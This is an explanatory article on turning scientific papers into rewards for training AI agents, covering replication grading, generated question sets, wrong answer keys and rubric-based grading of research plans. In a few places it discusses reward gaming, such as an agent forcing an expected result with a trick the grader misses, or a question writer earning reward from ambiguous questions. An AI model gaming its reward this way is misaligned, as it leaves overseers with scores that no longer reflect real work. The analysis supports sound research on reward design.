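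By the grader's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the held-out science tasks. Both results are well above chance, since three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. Faraday trained on the machine-learning tasks, so the science tasks are the better measure of what it learned. Its average score on the science tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

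These results depend on whether the grader can recognise good work. To test this, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of attempts from 20 experts who had PhDs or were studying for them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, two rankings with a tau of t agree on (1 + t)/2 of the pairs.

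| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric grader, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric grader and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Grader without task-specific rubrics, and an expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric grader agrees with experts on more than the 50% of pairs expected by chance, and comes fairly close to the rate at which experts agree with each other. However, it is much more consistent than it is accurate by the experts' standard. Averaging three gradings reduces random noise but not any bias they share. The rubrics raised agreement with experts very little. The researchers chose tasks on which the two graders disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

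Falck and colleagues also asked experts to compare the agents directly. The experts preferred 29 of 41 Faraday attempts to both Claude's and Codex's. But the researchers had picked attempts that the grader strongly favored, so the result shows that the grader is often right when it strongly favors Faraday. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday's work in general.

The grading may also be biased, because GPT-5.5 marked the work but was one of the competitors and wrote code for Faraday in the final stage of training and in the tests. If it gives higher marks to code like its own, Claude is at a disadvantage against both other agents. If it tends to miss the mistakes it makes when programming, it will miss some of them in Faraday's work too. Neither bias clearly explains why Faraday beat GPT-5.5, since both agents would benefit.

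Faraday's lead could instead come from having been trained on what this grader rewards, which the other agents were not. The researchers tested a version of this explanation by having Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the grader's feedback. The scores barely improved, so written instructions about what the grader rewards are not enough to close the gap. But reinforcement learning can teach habits that no prompt captures, and some of those may raise the score without improving the science. Scoring the agents with another company's grader and having experts rank randomly chosen attempts would help settle the question.

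Replica also grades attempts as if every paper were right. An agent that runs a faithful experiment and finds that the claim fails might score 1 on implementation, computing time and integrity but 0 on matching the figure and supporting the claim, for an average of 0.6. An attempt that used a trick to force the expected result could score close to 1 if the grader missed the trick. This may seldom matter with well-known papers, but if a developer drew tasks from the literature at large, where many findings fail to replicate, the reward would sometimes encourage the agent to confirm a false finding.

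For the same reason, Faraday's failures say little about the papers. It failed to replicate several results that the researchers are confident were sound, and they warn against reading its failures as evidence of problems in the original research. (In another study, experts rejected the conclusions of agents that had done open-ended research of their own.)

### Cost, speed and reach

| Check | Cost and speed | What a pass settles | Reach |
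|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | An ordinary computer for small proofs, 96 cores for one of the largest; people must read the statement | The stated theorem is true | Mathematics and the mathematical parts of other sciences |
| Calculation | Usually seconds, at almost no cost | The number is right for the problem as set up | Questions with known equations |
| Rerunning code | Minutes to days, depending on the analysis | The published code and data give the published result | Papers that share both |
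| Rebuilding from the paper | In Replica, up to an hour per attempt, plus up to ten minutes per grading | A separate version gives a similar result, if the grader is right | Experiments that fit on a computer |

The time spent on rebuilding adds up quickly in training. Each step of Faraday's training used ten tasks with eight attempts apiece. If every attempt took the full hour, a step would require 80 hours of work on a seventh of a processor and then up to 40 hours of grading, whereas a calculator could check 80 answers almost instantly.

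None of the four checks can make new observations, so they can't confirm the central claims of laboratory biology and chemistry, clinical medicine, psychology or field ecology. They can still find mistakes in how researchers in those fields analysed their data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in much of empirical science, verifying a claim requires testing it against nature, through controls, well-chosen experiments and independent replications. It warns that agents which speed up only the analysis may produce many plausible but false findings.

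Independent replications could not keep up with the number of papers published. The Many Labs project repeated fewer than 30 psychology studies in several years, according to the American think tank IFP, while researchers in all fields publish about three million papers a year.

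## Turning papers into questions with fixed answers

A program can mark an answer to a fixed-answer question in a fraction of a second, far faster than an agent can rerun or rebuild an experiment. The reward therefore takes almost no compute, but any mistake in the question or its answer key affects every attempt at that question.

### From a finding to a question

Suppose a paper reports that a bacterium survives an antibiotic because a protein pumps the drug out of the cell. (The example is invented.) The bacterium normally tolerates 64 milligrams of the drug per liter. When the researchers deleted the gene for the protein, gene P, it tolerated only 4. A careless writer might turn this into a bad question:

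> In the study, how much antibiotic did the bacterium tolerate without gene P?

Without the paper, a reader can't tell which study this question refers to or work out the answer, 4, from knowledge of biology. A policy could only guess, and training would reinforce its lucky guesses. Asking "How do bacteria resist antibiotics?" removes the reference to the study, but that question has several right answers, because some bacteria pump the drug out, others destroy it, and others change the molecule it attacks.

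A better question supplies the observations and asks for the explanation:

> A bacterium tolerates 64 milligrams of an antibiotic per liter. Without gene P, it tolerates only 4, and more of the drug builds up inside its cells. Neither version breaks down the drug. What does the protein made by gene P most likely do?

The writer now needs wrong options that would tempt someone with partial knowledge: the protein destroys the drug, changes the drug's target, or slows the drug's entry into the cell. Slower entry would also explain the evidence, so the question must add that the drug enters both versions equally fast. Then only a pump explains everything. Findings that take a paragraph to explain don't fit this format and suit a rubric better.

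### How WildSci automates the work

For WildSci, Liu and colleagues had language models and simple programs do all of this in seven steps:

1. Choose papers. The researchers sampled articles from *Nature Communications* in nine disciplines and used only the text, without figures or tables.
2. Draft questions. A model wrote three questions per paper, each with four options, a key and an explanation. Its prompt included two questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as examples.
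3. Remove dependence on the paper. The prompt banned phrases such as "according to the paper", and a keyword filter dropped questions that mentioned figures, sections or detailed results.
4. Remove overlap with test sets. A program looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in three public tests, and found none.
5. Add wrong options. A model expanded the four options to ten, reworded the question and removed obvious clues.
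6. Test answerability. Two models answered each question four times. They could also choose "None of the above / The question is unanswerable", and the researchers dropped any question for which most votes went to that option.
7. Grade difficulty. The researchers sorted the questions into four groups by how well the eight votes matched the key.

The 56,000 questions average 82 words. About 40% involve a calculation, 38% ask about causes or mechanisms, and 22% ask about methods or concepts.

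The extra options make lucky guesses rarer. If a policy answers a question eight times by guessing at random, at least one guess will match the key 90% of the time with four options and 57% of the time with ten. When only one of the eight answers matches, GRPO gives it the largest possible advantage. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a small model trained on the original four-option questions averaged 28.8% on the three public tests, and one trained on the ten-option versions averaged 31.8%. The step that added the options also reworded the questions, so the extra options may not account for the whole gain.

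In step 5, the model that rewrote the questions had the draft and its solution but not the paper, and its prompt allowed it to replace a weak question with a new one on the same topic. Some of the final answer keys may therefore come from the model rather than from a paper. Step 4 is also limited, because a program that compares exact words will miss a test question that has been reworded.

### Agreement among models

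Liu and colleagues asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 500 questions from each of the four groups:

| Group | How the eight votes compare with the key | Rated clear and answerable | Rated undergraduate-specialist level or harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Aligned | All match it | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| Majority Aligned | Most match it | 89.4% | 59.0% |
| Majority Divergent | Most agree on another answer | 87.4% | 60.4% |
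| All Divergent | No answer gets more than half | 71.2% | 70.6% |

The votes are a reasonable guide to whether a question is clear, but a weaker guide to whether its answer key is correct. The eight votes come from only two models, which voted four times each, and one of them belongs to the Qwen family, which also wrote the questions. If both models learned the same mistake from similar text, all eight votes can match a wrong key.

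The researchers also compared the keys with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pro chose the keyed answer for 96% of the All Aligned sample but only 80% of the Majority Aligned sample. In the Majority Aligned sample, the two models gave the same answer to 80.6% of questions, and 11.2% of those shared answers differed from the key. So for about 9% of these questions (0.806 × 0.112), either the key is wrong or two strong models made the same mistake. Someone has to check the evidence to find out which, because more voting can't settle it.

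Filtering by agreement also favors what the models already know. In the early 1980s, most doctors did not believe that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A language model trained on the textbooks of the time would have answered stress or acid, and a question from the first papers on the bacterium would have been classed as Majority Divergent, alongside questions whose keys really are wrong. The same filter would have correctly caught a question based on the arsenic paper. A developer who trains only on All Aligned questions gets fewer wrong keys but mostly teaches the policy what larger models already know. Surprising findings are the main reason to use new papers instead of textbooks, and they are the most likely to be filtered out.

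### Learning the format or learning to reason

During training, the model earns a reward of 1 for choosing the option that matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The options appear in a new order on each pass through the data, so memorizing the letter of each answer doesn't help. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the All Aligned questions.

| Public test | Before training | After training |
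|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 18.1% | 23.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Average | 24.5% | 31.8% |

About half of the total gain comes from MMLU-Pro. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model began at about that level and ended only a little above it. Training on the Majority Aligned questions instead brought it to 25.8%. A model twice as large started with a higher average, 31.8%, and reached 36.3%.

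A program has to find the answer in a model's response, so a weak model can gain points just by learning to state its choice clearly. To separate this from better reasoning, Liu and colleagues tracked the share of MMLU-Pro responses from which the program could extract an answer. That share was 89% after five training steps and about 95% after twenty. Accuracy kept rising long after that, so clearer formatting can't explain the later gains.

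That rules out the simplest explanation, but a model can also learn tricks for multiple-choice tests, such as eliminating options that look invented. All three public tests are multiple choice, and WildSci's question writer had been given examples from one of them. Accuracy rose steadily in chemistry, physics and engineering, which WildSci covers well, but unevenly in law, history and philosophy, which it hardly covers. This is the best evidence that the gains reflect more than test-taking skill. On a mathematics test without options, the small model improved only from 55.5% to 57.0%, but that test isn't about science. Science questions without options would be a better check.

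Better test scores are weak evidence that the answer keys are true. When the researchers added the Majority Divergent questions to the two aligned groups, the average score was 31.0%, close to the 31.8% from All Aligned questions alone. Most of the disputed keys may be right, or the model may improve despite many wrong keys because it is mainly learning general habits, such as working through every option.

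### Matching topics and adding search

WildSci draws on one journal, so its mix of topics follows what that journal publishes. For *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) produced 345,000 biology questions from 77,700 articles, then matched the questions' topics to those of recent research. They cut each article into passages and had a language model rate each one, to filter out reference lists and copyright notices. With a second prompt, they had a model write a question from the passage, and with a third, they had a model grade the question.

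For the multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the set, the grader had the passage as well as the question, so it could catch an answer key that misstated the source. WildSci's voters could not do this, but they were better placed to detect questions that couldn't be answered without the source. A pipeline could use both checks.

A source-aware grader can still pass a question that depends too much on its source. One BioAlchemy question, about simulations of competing virus strains, asks which factor makes a cell release more viruses, and more infectious ones, but also makes the cell more likely to die too soon. The answer depends on how the simulations link these quantities, and a reader who hasn't seen the simulations has to guess.

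To match the questions' topics to those of biology articles, Hsu and colleagues took the subject labels of about 210,000 articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and had a language model label the questions in the same way. A program then removed questions on overrepresented topics until the two distributions were close. The total variation distance between them, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), fell from 0.52 to 0.21. It was 0.71 for a competing set of textbook questions, partly because computational biology accounted for 45% of the PubMed articles and less than 1% of the textbook questions.

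The reward runs from 0 to 2 and depends mainly on the answer, with small bonuses for format and small penalties for repeating answers. Training on 150,000 questions raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five biology tests from 33.7% to 42.8%.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 5.8% | 15.2% |
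| PubMedQA (questions about abstracts) | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| GPQA, biology only | 42.6% | 62.1% |

The largest gain is on GPQA's biology questions, but there are only 19 of them, so it amounts to about four more correct answers. Without that test, the average gain is 6.5 points. In PubMedQA, the model reads an abstract and answers a question about its findings. This is the test closest to checking a claim against a text, and scores on it did not improve.

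The evidence that topic matching caused the gains is thin. Hsu and colleagues trained a model on four versions of the data. The version closest to PubMed gave the best score, 41.8%, while the other three gave scores between 39.4% and 40.4%, in no clear order. The researchers had matched all four versions to some extent and did not test a random sample of the original questions. They also trained the same model on Nemotron-Science, whose questions a language model wrote without any papers. The model averaged 39.2% with Nemotron-Science and 40.4% with BioAlchemy, although Nemotron-Science had 29,000 questions and BioAlchemy had 50,000. These tests therefore showed little benefit from drawing the questions from papers.

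WildSci and BioAlchemy make the policy answer from memory. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) instead trains it to look for evidence, using 60,000 questions and a searchable collection of 16 million PubMed abstracts. GPT-4.1 wrote three questions from each sampled abstract, following ten categories that the researchers developed with biologists. Each answer is a single name or term, such as the gene that causes sickle cell anemia. The whole set cost about $600.

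The policy writes search queries, reads the results and gives an answer. It earns 1 if the answer exactly matches the key or a listed synonym, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4.1 also supplied the synonyms, so that the program doesn't reject "apolipoprotein C3" when the key is "APOC3". Training affects only the words the policy writes, not the abstracts it retrieves.

With this training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 51.0% of the test questions right. The same model got 36.5% with search results but without this training, and 27.5% with no search. On BioASQ, a set of questions written by people, training raised the score with search from 29.7% to 44.8%, according to the paper's table, though its text reports a smaller gain of 9.3 points.

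Some of this success comes from matching words. Questions often repeated the wording of their source abstract, which made the abstract easy to find, so GPT-4.1 paraphrased half of the questions. The trained model got 57.2% of the original questions right but only 44.9% of the paraphrased ones. As training went on, the model came to pick out keywords, search and answer with very little reasoning about what it had found.

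Taking each answer from a single abstract is a more serious problem when the policy can search millions of others, because some may support a different answer. If a question comes from an abstract that links a disease to gene X, a policy that finds another abstract linking it to gene Y gets no reward for a defensible answer. One of the example questions asks for the most effective drug for nerve damage caused by a certain cancer treatment. A single abstract cannot establish that, and the next trial may change the answer. *PaperSearchQA* reports that expert reviewers found few such cases, and suggests retrieving all the relevant papers to check for conflicts.

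| | WildSci | BioAlchemy | PaperSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56,000 | 345,000 | 60,000 |
| Source | Articles from one journal | 77,700 biology articles | PubMed abstracts |
| Answer | One of ten options | Mostly multiple choice | A name or short term |
| Search allowed | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | 1 or 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 or 0 |
| Result | 24.5% to 31.8% (1.5B model) | 33.7% to 42.8% (8B model) | 36.5% to 51.0% (7B model) |

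The gains can't be compared directly, because the tests and starting models differ.

### A question writer that learns

All three sets are fixed, so as a policy improves, more of their questions become too easy for it to learn from. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the questions change during training. One model acts as both writer and solver. The writer reads a document and produces a question and an answer key, and the solver answers the question without seeing the document. This difference in access lets the writer set questions that the solver finds hard, even though both are the same model.

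The solver answers each question eight times and earns 1 for each answer that matches the key. The writer's reward depends on how much those results vary. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which can be rewritten as

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the variance is largest when that term is zero, at p = 1/2. The variance is zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails.

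Variance is a sensible target because it measures how strongly a question can affect training. SPICE uses a form of GRPO in which an answer's advantage is simply its reward minus the group's average. When a share p of the answers is correct, each correct answer gets 1 − p and each wrong one gets −p. The average squared advantage is then

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The writer does not receive the variance itself but exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02), which puts the reward on a scale up to 1:

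| Correct answers, out of eight | Variance | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A question in the wrong format costs the writer 0.1.

The questions did get harder. Given a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, the writer asked early in training for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gave the moon's distance and both diameters, and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to work out that the two distances are in the same ratio as the two diameters. A fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the writer improved, while on questions from a fixed writer, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85% over training.

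Over training, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 35.8% to 44.9% on a set of mathematics and general reasoning tests. Rewarding the writer every time the solver failed gave only 40.7%, probably because impossible questions are the surest way to make a solver fail. In another comparison, the model reached 43.9% when trained with documents and 40.7% without them. A writer without documents has to invent its answer keys, and in R-Zero, an earlier system of that kind, the share of correct keys fell from 79% to 63% within a few rounds.

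However, a solver can also succeed half the time because a question is badly written. If two options are equally defensible and the solver alternates between them, the writer receives the full reward. If the solver can only guess, the writer would still receive about 0.68 on average with four options, as in SPICE, and about 0.32 with ten. The reward includes no check that the answer key is right. SPICE relies on its prompt and its documents to keep the key correct, and the documents are web pages and mathematical texts. Research papers have conflicting results and unstated assumptions, so they would give the writer more opportunities to get reward from ambiguous questions.

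### Wrong answer keys

Even experts write wrong answer keys, and selecting for difficult questions tends to gather the ones with wrong keys. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. Its creators wanted questions that AI could not answer, and they offered $500,000 in prizes. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they first tried each question on several leading models. Only the questions that the models failed went on to expert reviewers, about 13,000 from more than 70,000 attempts.

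A screen that keeps the questions models fail will also keep those with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The screen keeps 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If better models solved 95% of the 950, only about 48 of them would remain, and more than half of the questions kept would have wrong keys. Unless someone corrects the keys, the hardest questions in any collection become less trustworthy as models improve.

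The expert reviewers who were supposed to catch such mistakes spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Scale AI later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. FutureHouse's figure measures conflict with the literature, which can itself be wrong, but either rate is high for a test on which the leading models then scored about 25% or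 less.

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published a broader correction, *HLE-Verified*. Experts examined all 2,500 questions, and several AI models attempted each one eight times as a cross-check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the questions were therefore repaired or left uncertain, but not necessarily because their answer keys were wrong. Some repairs added a missing assumption or fixed an ambiguous sentence, and some questions stayed uncertain because the reviewers lacked the right expertise.

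Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer key had been wrong. On those questions, the models' answers had often been right, or there had been no right answer. The reviewers could see the models' answers, though, so part of the gain may come from repairs that moved the key toward those answers. To limit this, Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts.

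Errors in an answer key do more harm in training than in a test. If a policy answers a question correctly seven times and once gives the wrong answer listed in the key, GRPO strongly reinforces that wrong answer and makes the correct one less likely.

A developer can avoid most wrong keys by keeping only questions that models answer as expected, as in WildSci's All Aligned group, but this loses most of what is new. Keeping the questions that models fail preserves the new findings but also the wrong keys. FutureHouse's audit suggests separating the two by treating each question and its key as a claim, searching the literature for evidence on it, and sending conflicts to an expert. This takes far more work than a vote, so it makes sense only for questions on which models disagree with the key. Some of these will still have no clear answer, like the one-fifth of FutureHouse's sample that depended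 on interpretation. A test can list such questions as uncertain, but a reward of 1 or 0 can't express that uncertainty, so a developer should drop them from training.

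## Turning papers into grading criteria for open-ended work

Two scientists with the same goal may propose different experiments, and both plans may be good, so a research plan has no answer key. A grader can still check whether a plan has the features that any good plan needs, such as a fair comparison. Published papers are a convenient source of such criteria because their authors have already found out what the problem requires. The rubrics for replicating experiments are applied to code and results, but a grader using a rubric for a plan has only the text to judge.

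### From a paper to ten criteria

Goel and colleagues drew 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers and built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight fields. For each paper, a language model picks up to three ideas that it rates as new. For each idea, it writes a goal describing the problem the scientists faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference plan that follows the paper. A different model cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best of the candidate goals.

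One of these goals is to improve the documentation of software tools that language models use. The plan must do this by learning from the models' own attempts to use the tools, and the method must be fully automated and work for many tools. About half of the ten criteria repeat requirements like these. The others cover points that the goal leaves out, such as trying each tool in many different ways.

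In training, the policy writes eight plans for each goal, and the frozen copy of the starting model grades them using the criteria and the reference plan. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, because small models otherwise grade too leniently. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which require, for example, a specific method and a reasonable cost. The criterion counts as met only if that part violates none of them.

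reward = criteria met / total number of criteria − penalty for breaking the format

A plan that meets seven of the ten criteria gets a reward of 0.7. This partial credit lets GRPO rank eight imperfect plans, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give them all 0.

The format rule limits the finished plan to 750 words but doesn't limit the policy's reasoning beforehand. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early training runs. A longer plan is more likely to touch on any given criterion, and language models tend to give long answers higher grades. The limit means the policy has to cut something to add a new paragraph, which would otherwise have almost no downside and may gain another tenth of a point.

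### One criterion, three plans

One of the criteria for the documentation goal is that the method should prevent overfitting by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop editing. Overfitting here means that the text becomes tailored to the practice tasks and less useful for others. Three invented plans show how the criterion can go right or wrong:

| What the plan proposes | Verdict of a literal grader | Quality of the proposal |
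|---|---|---|
| Measure how much each edit changes the text, and stop when two versions are nearly identical | Met | A workable rule |
| Stop adaptively once consecutive versions indicate a risk of overfitting | Met | Restates the requirement without a rule |
| Test each version on tasks kept out of the editing process, and stop when results no longer improve | Not met | Measures overfitting directly, so probably better than the paper's rule |

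Goel and colleagues have safeguards against both mistakes. The guideline requiring a specific method should catch the restatement, and the grader's prompt allows other design choices if they are valid and well justified. But the grader has to understand the problem to apply these safeguards reliably, and the rubric was supposed to reduce the need for that understanding.

### What the experts and the jury found

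Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the starting model's on 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgments. All three preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the starting model's plan on 2.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 77% of comparisons for meeting the goal's requirements and 73% for scientific soundness, but in only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The word limit kept the plans short, but they still became more complicated.

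The experts also rated the criteria on a five-point scale, and judged 84% of them at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. The other 16%, or between one and two criteria in a typical rubric of ten, scored 3 or lower, where 3 means a design choice that a good plan could replace with another.

For medicine and the preprints, Goel and colleagues relied on a jury of three stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Its scores show relative gains of 12 to 22%, or three to six percentage points:

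| Source of the goals | Criteria met before training | After training on the same kind of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Medical papers | 39.6% | 45.0% |
| Preprints | 27.3% | 30.6% |

Only the experts' 70% is independent of the grading method, because they compared the plans before they saw the criteria. But they judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out. The 84% figure is about the criteria, not the plans, and doesn't show whether a rubric leaves out something important. The jury replaced the grader but used the same kind of rubric, so a fault in the criteria would affect both the training and the test.

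When the jury's models compared plans without the rubrics, the results were much weaker outside machine learning. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained model's plans for only 29% of the medical goals and 29% of the preprint goals, though GPT-5 and Gemini preferred them in 56 to 69% of cases. The evidence that training improved plans in those fields therefore depends heavily on the rubrics.

The jury was also far stricter than the experts. When the experts considered a criterion met, each model on the jury agreed only 22 to 49% of the time. The experts judged that the starting model met 74% of the criteria and the trained model 80%. That six-point gain is about the same as the jury's for machine learning, so the jury may be a fair guide to the size of an improvement, even though its absolute scores are much too low by the experts' standard.

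Changing the rubric as well as the grader gives a more independent test. *COGTRL* (2026) did this for models that generate research ideas. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's overall score from 51.6 to 57.6, but its feasibility score fell from 59.8 to 42.1. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study had noticed the same weakness.

### Criteria that repeat the question

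A criterion that repeats the goal is easy to satisfy without planning anything. For example, the documentation goal asks for a fully automated method, and one criterion checks that the method is fully automated. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, call this criterion leakage. They measured it by giving a language model each question with its criteria and asking which criteria it could infer directly from the question.

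| Set of questions and criteria | Criteria that the question gives away |
|---|---|
| PaperGym (training set) | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprints | 34.1% |

PaperGym keeps leakage low by drawing the question and the reference answer from different parts of each paper. A model writes the question from the paper's goal and background, and the answer from its method and experiments. Another model proposes grading criteria, some based on the question alone and some on both the question and the answer. It then merges them and keeps the ten that matter most to the answer. The set has 20,000 questions from computer science, physics and economics.

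Goel and colleagues' gain of about six points on machine-learning goals could in principle have come entirely from the 31% of criteria that are leaked in the goals. Reporting the gains on leaked and unleaked criteria separately would show whether it did. The experts preferred the trained model's plans, which suggests that paraphrasing the goals was not the main cause of the gain.

Some leakage is also legitimate. If a goal demands a fully automated method, a plan that needs manual work should lose points. Such a criterion does harm only when the grader accepts a promise of automation in place of a method. Removing leaked criteria has a drawback, because the less a question reveals about a criterion, the more likely a good plan is to leave it out. The most useful criteria are those that an expert could work out from the question but that a plan that only paraphrases the question would not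 meet.

### Using the rubric twice

Wang and colleagues use each rubric in two stages of training. The first is self-distillation. The model writes a plan from the question alone. A copy of the model that is also given the rubric then calculates, at every word of that plan, how likely each possible next word is, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. This gives the model feedback on every word, whereas GRPO gives it one number for the whole plan.

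The second stage is GRPO, with a reward that weights the paper's own criteria at 70% and seven general ones at 30%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, either stage alone raised the average score on five rubric-graded tests from 33.7 to about 35.9. Self-distillation followed by GRPO raised it to 38.6.

To compare PaperGym with earlier data, Wang and colleagues trained one small model on PaperGym's computer-science questions and another on RubricHub Science. Three judge models, which did not see the criteria, then scored plans from both models and from the untrained model for 685 of Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals. The PaperGym model had the best plan for 58.1% of the goals, the RubricHub model for 28.2% and the untrained model for 13.7%.

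This is good evidence that PaperGym is the better training set for machine-learning plans, but it doesn't show that lower leakage is the reason. PaperGym's computer-science papers may be closer in subject to the test. Both models were trained only with self-distillation, so the comparison doesn't test the rubrics as rewards. When Wang and colleagues added GRPO, the model's rubric scores rose, but its win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.6% to 68.2%. They attribute the drop partly to longer answers written to match more criteria.

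### Adding a check of the final answer

Some open-ended questions have a reference answer, even if a good response also needs an explanation. For these, *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with a check of the final answer against the reference. OpenAI's o3 wrote the rubrics from the questions, without any source paper. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, less important ones have smaller weights, and the final answer has a weight of 4.

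reward = (4 × answer + sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (4 + sum of all the weights)

Here "answer" is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. One of their questions asks which ancestral traits distinguish archosaurs, the group that includes birds and crocodiles, from other reptiles. Its 14 criteria have a total weight of 11. A response with the wrong answer that met every criterion would earn 11/15, or 0.73, while one with the right answer that met half of the criteria by weight would earn 9.5/15, or 0.63. So a wrong answer lowers the reward substantially, but a thorough explanation can still outweigh it. Chen and colleagues mention an optional rule that caps the reward for wrong answers at one half.

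Adding the answer check to the rubrics helped considerably. The same model was trained on 100,000 open-ended questions with each kind of reward, then tested on graduate-level science questions without answer options. Its score rose from 16.3% to 18.7% with rubrics alone and to 23.6% with rubrics and the answer check.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that rewards from rubrics alone are too similar to one another, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with 0.24 when the answer counts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a narrow spread doesn't in itself weaken the training signal, but it magnifies the grader's mistakes. In the archosaur example, misjudging one essential criterion shifts a rubric-only reward by 1/11, or almost one standard deviation. With the answer check, the same mistake shifts the reward by 1/15, less than a third of a standard deviation. Misjudging the final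 answer shifts it by 4/15, more than a full standard deviation, so the answer check has to be accurate. (The comparison is rough, because the standard deviations come from responses to many different questions.)

A research plan has no final answer to check, but some other open-ended work has parts on which to base the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, bases half of the reward on the rubric and divides the rest among citation quality, format and use of search. In data analysis, the result itself may be checkable. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) found that rubrics gave some credit to 94% of 770 attempts, so they provide a signal even when few attempts reach the right result. Attempts with very high rubric scores succeeded more often, but small differences in score meant little.

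### Do these rewards favor copies of past papers?

A rubric drawn from a paper lists what the paper's authors thought of, so it will tend to favor plans that resemble the paper, possibly over plans with better ideas. A rubric drawn from the arsenic paper, for example, would have listed the precautions the paper described, and a plan with a stricter test for contamination would have earned nothing extra.

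GRPO can penalize a plan heavily for being different. Suppose seven of eight plans each meet nine criteria, and the other meets only eight because it replaces one of the paper's steps with a better one. That plan's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had failed completely and the others had been perfect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap.

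Goel and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They tell the model that writes the criteria to leave out minor details of the paper's solution, since other solutions may work, and they tell the grader that the reference plan is only one possible approach. They also leave judgments of novelty to the human researchers who set the goals, so the model only has to plan well.

Two of their experiments suggest that the model learned more than imitation. Training a small model to copy the reference plans lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%, while training it with the rubrics raised its score to 29.7%. The reference plans scored 24.1%, but they were vague summaries, so this doesn't mean that the model's plans were better than the papers'. A model trained only on medical papers met 29.8% of the criteria for machine-learning goals, up from 25.6%. Those papers don't teach machine-learning methods,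 so it probably learned habits that help in any field, such as being specific and including controls. Neither result shows how the grader treats an unusual plan that is better than the paper's.

The objection applies more strongly to PaperGym. Its grader compares each plan with the paper's own answer, and must mark a criterion as failed if the plan lacks technical details that the answer includes. Wang and colleagues reply that a rubric describes principles that many plans could satisfy. In their self-distillation experiments, a copy of the model given the rubric was a better teacher than a copy given the reference answer, by about one point on each of two tests. But both tests used rubrics produced by the same process, so they might not penalize a model for staying close to the papers.

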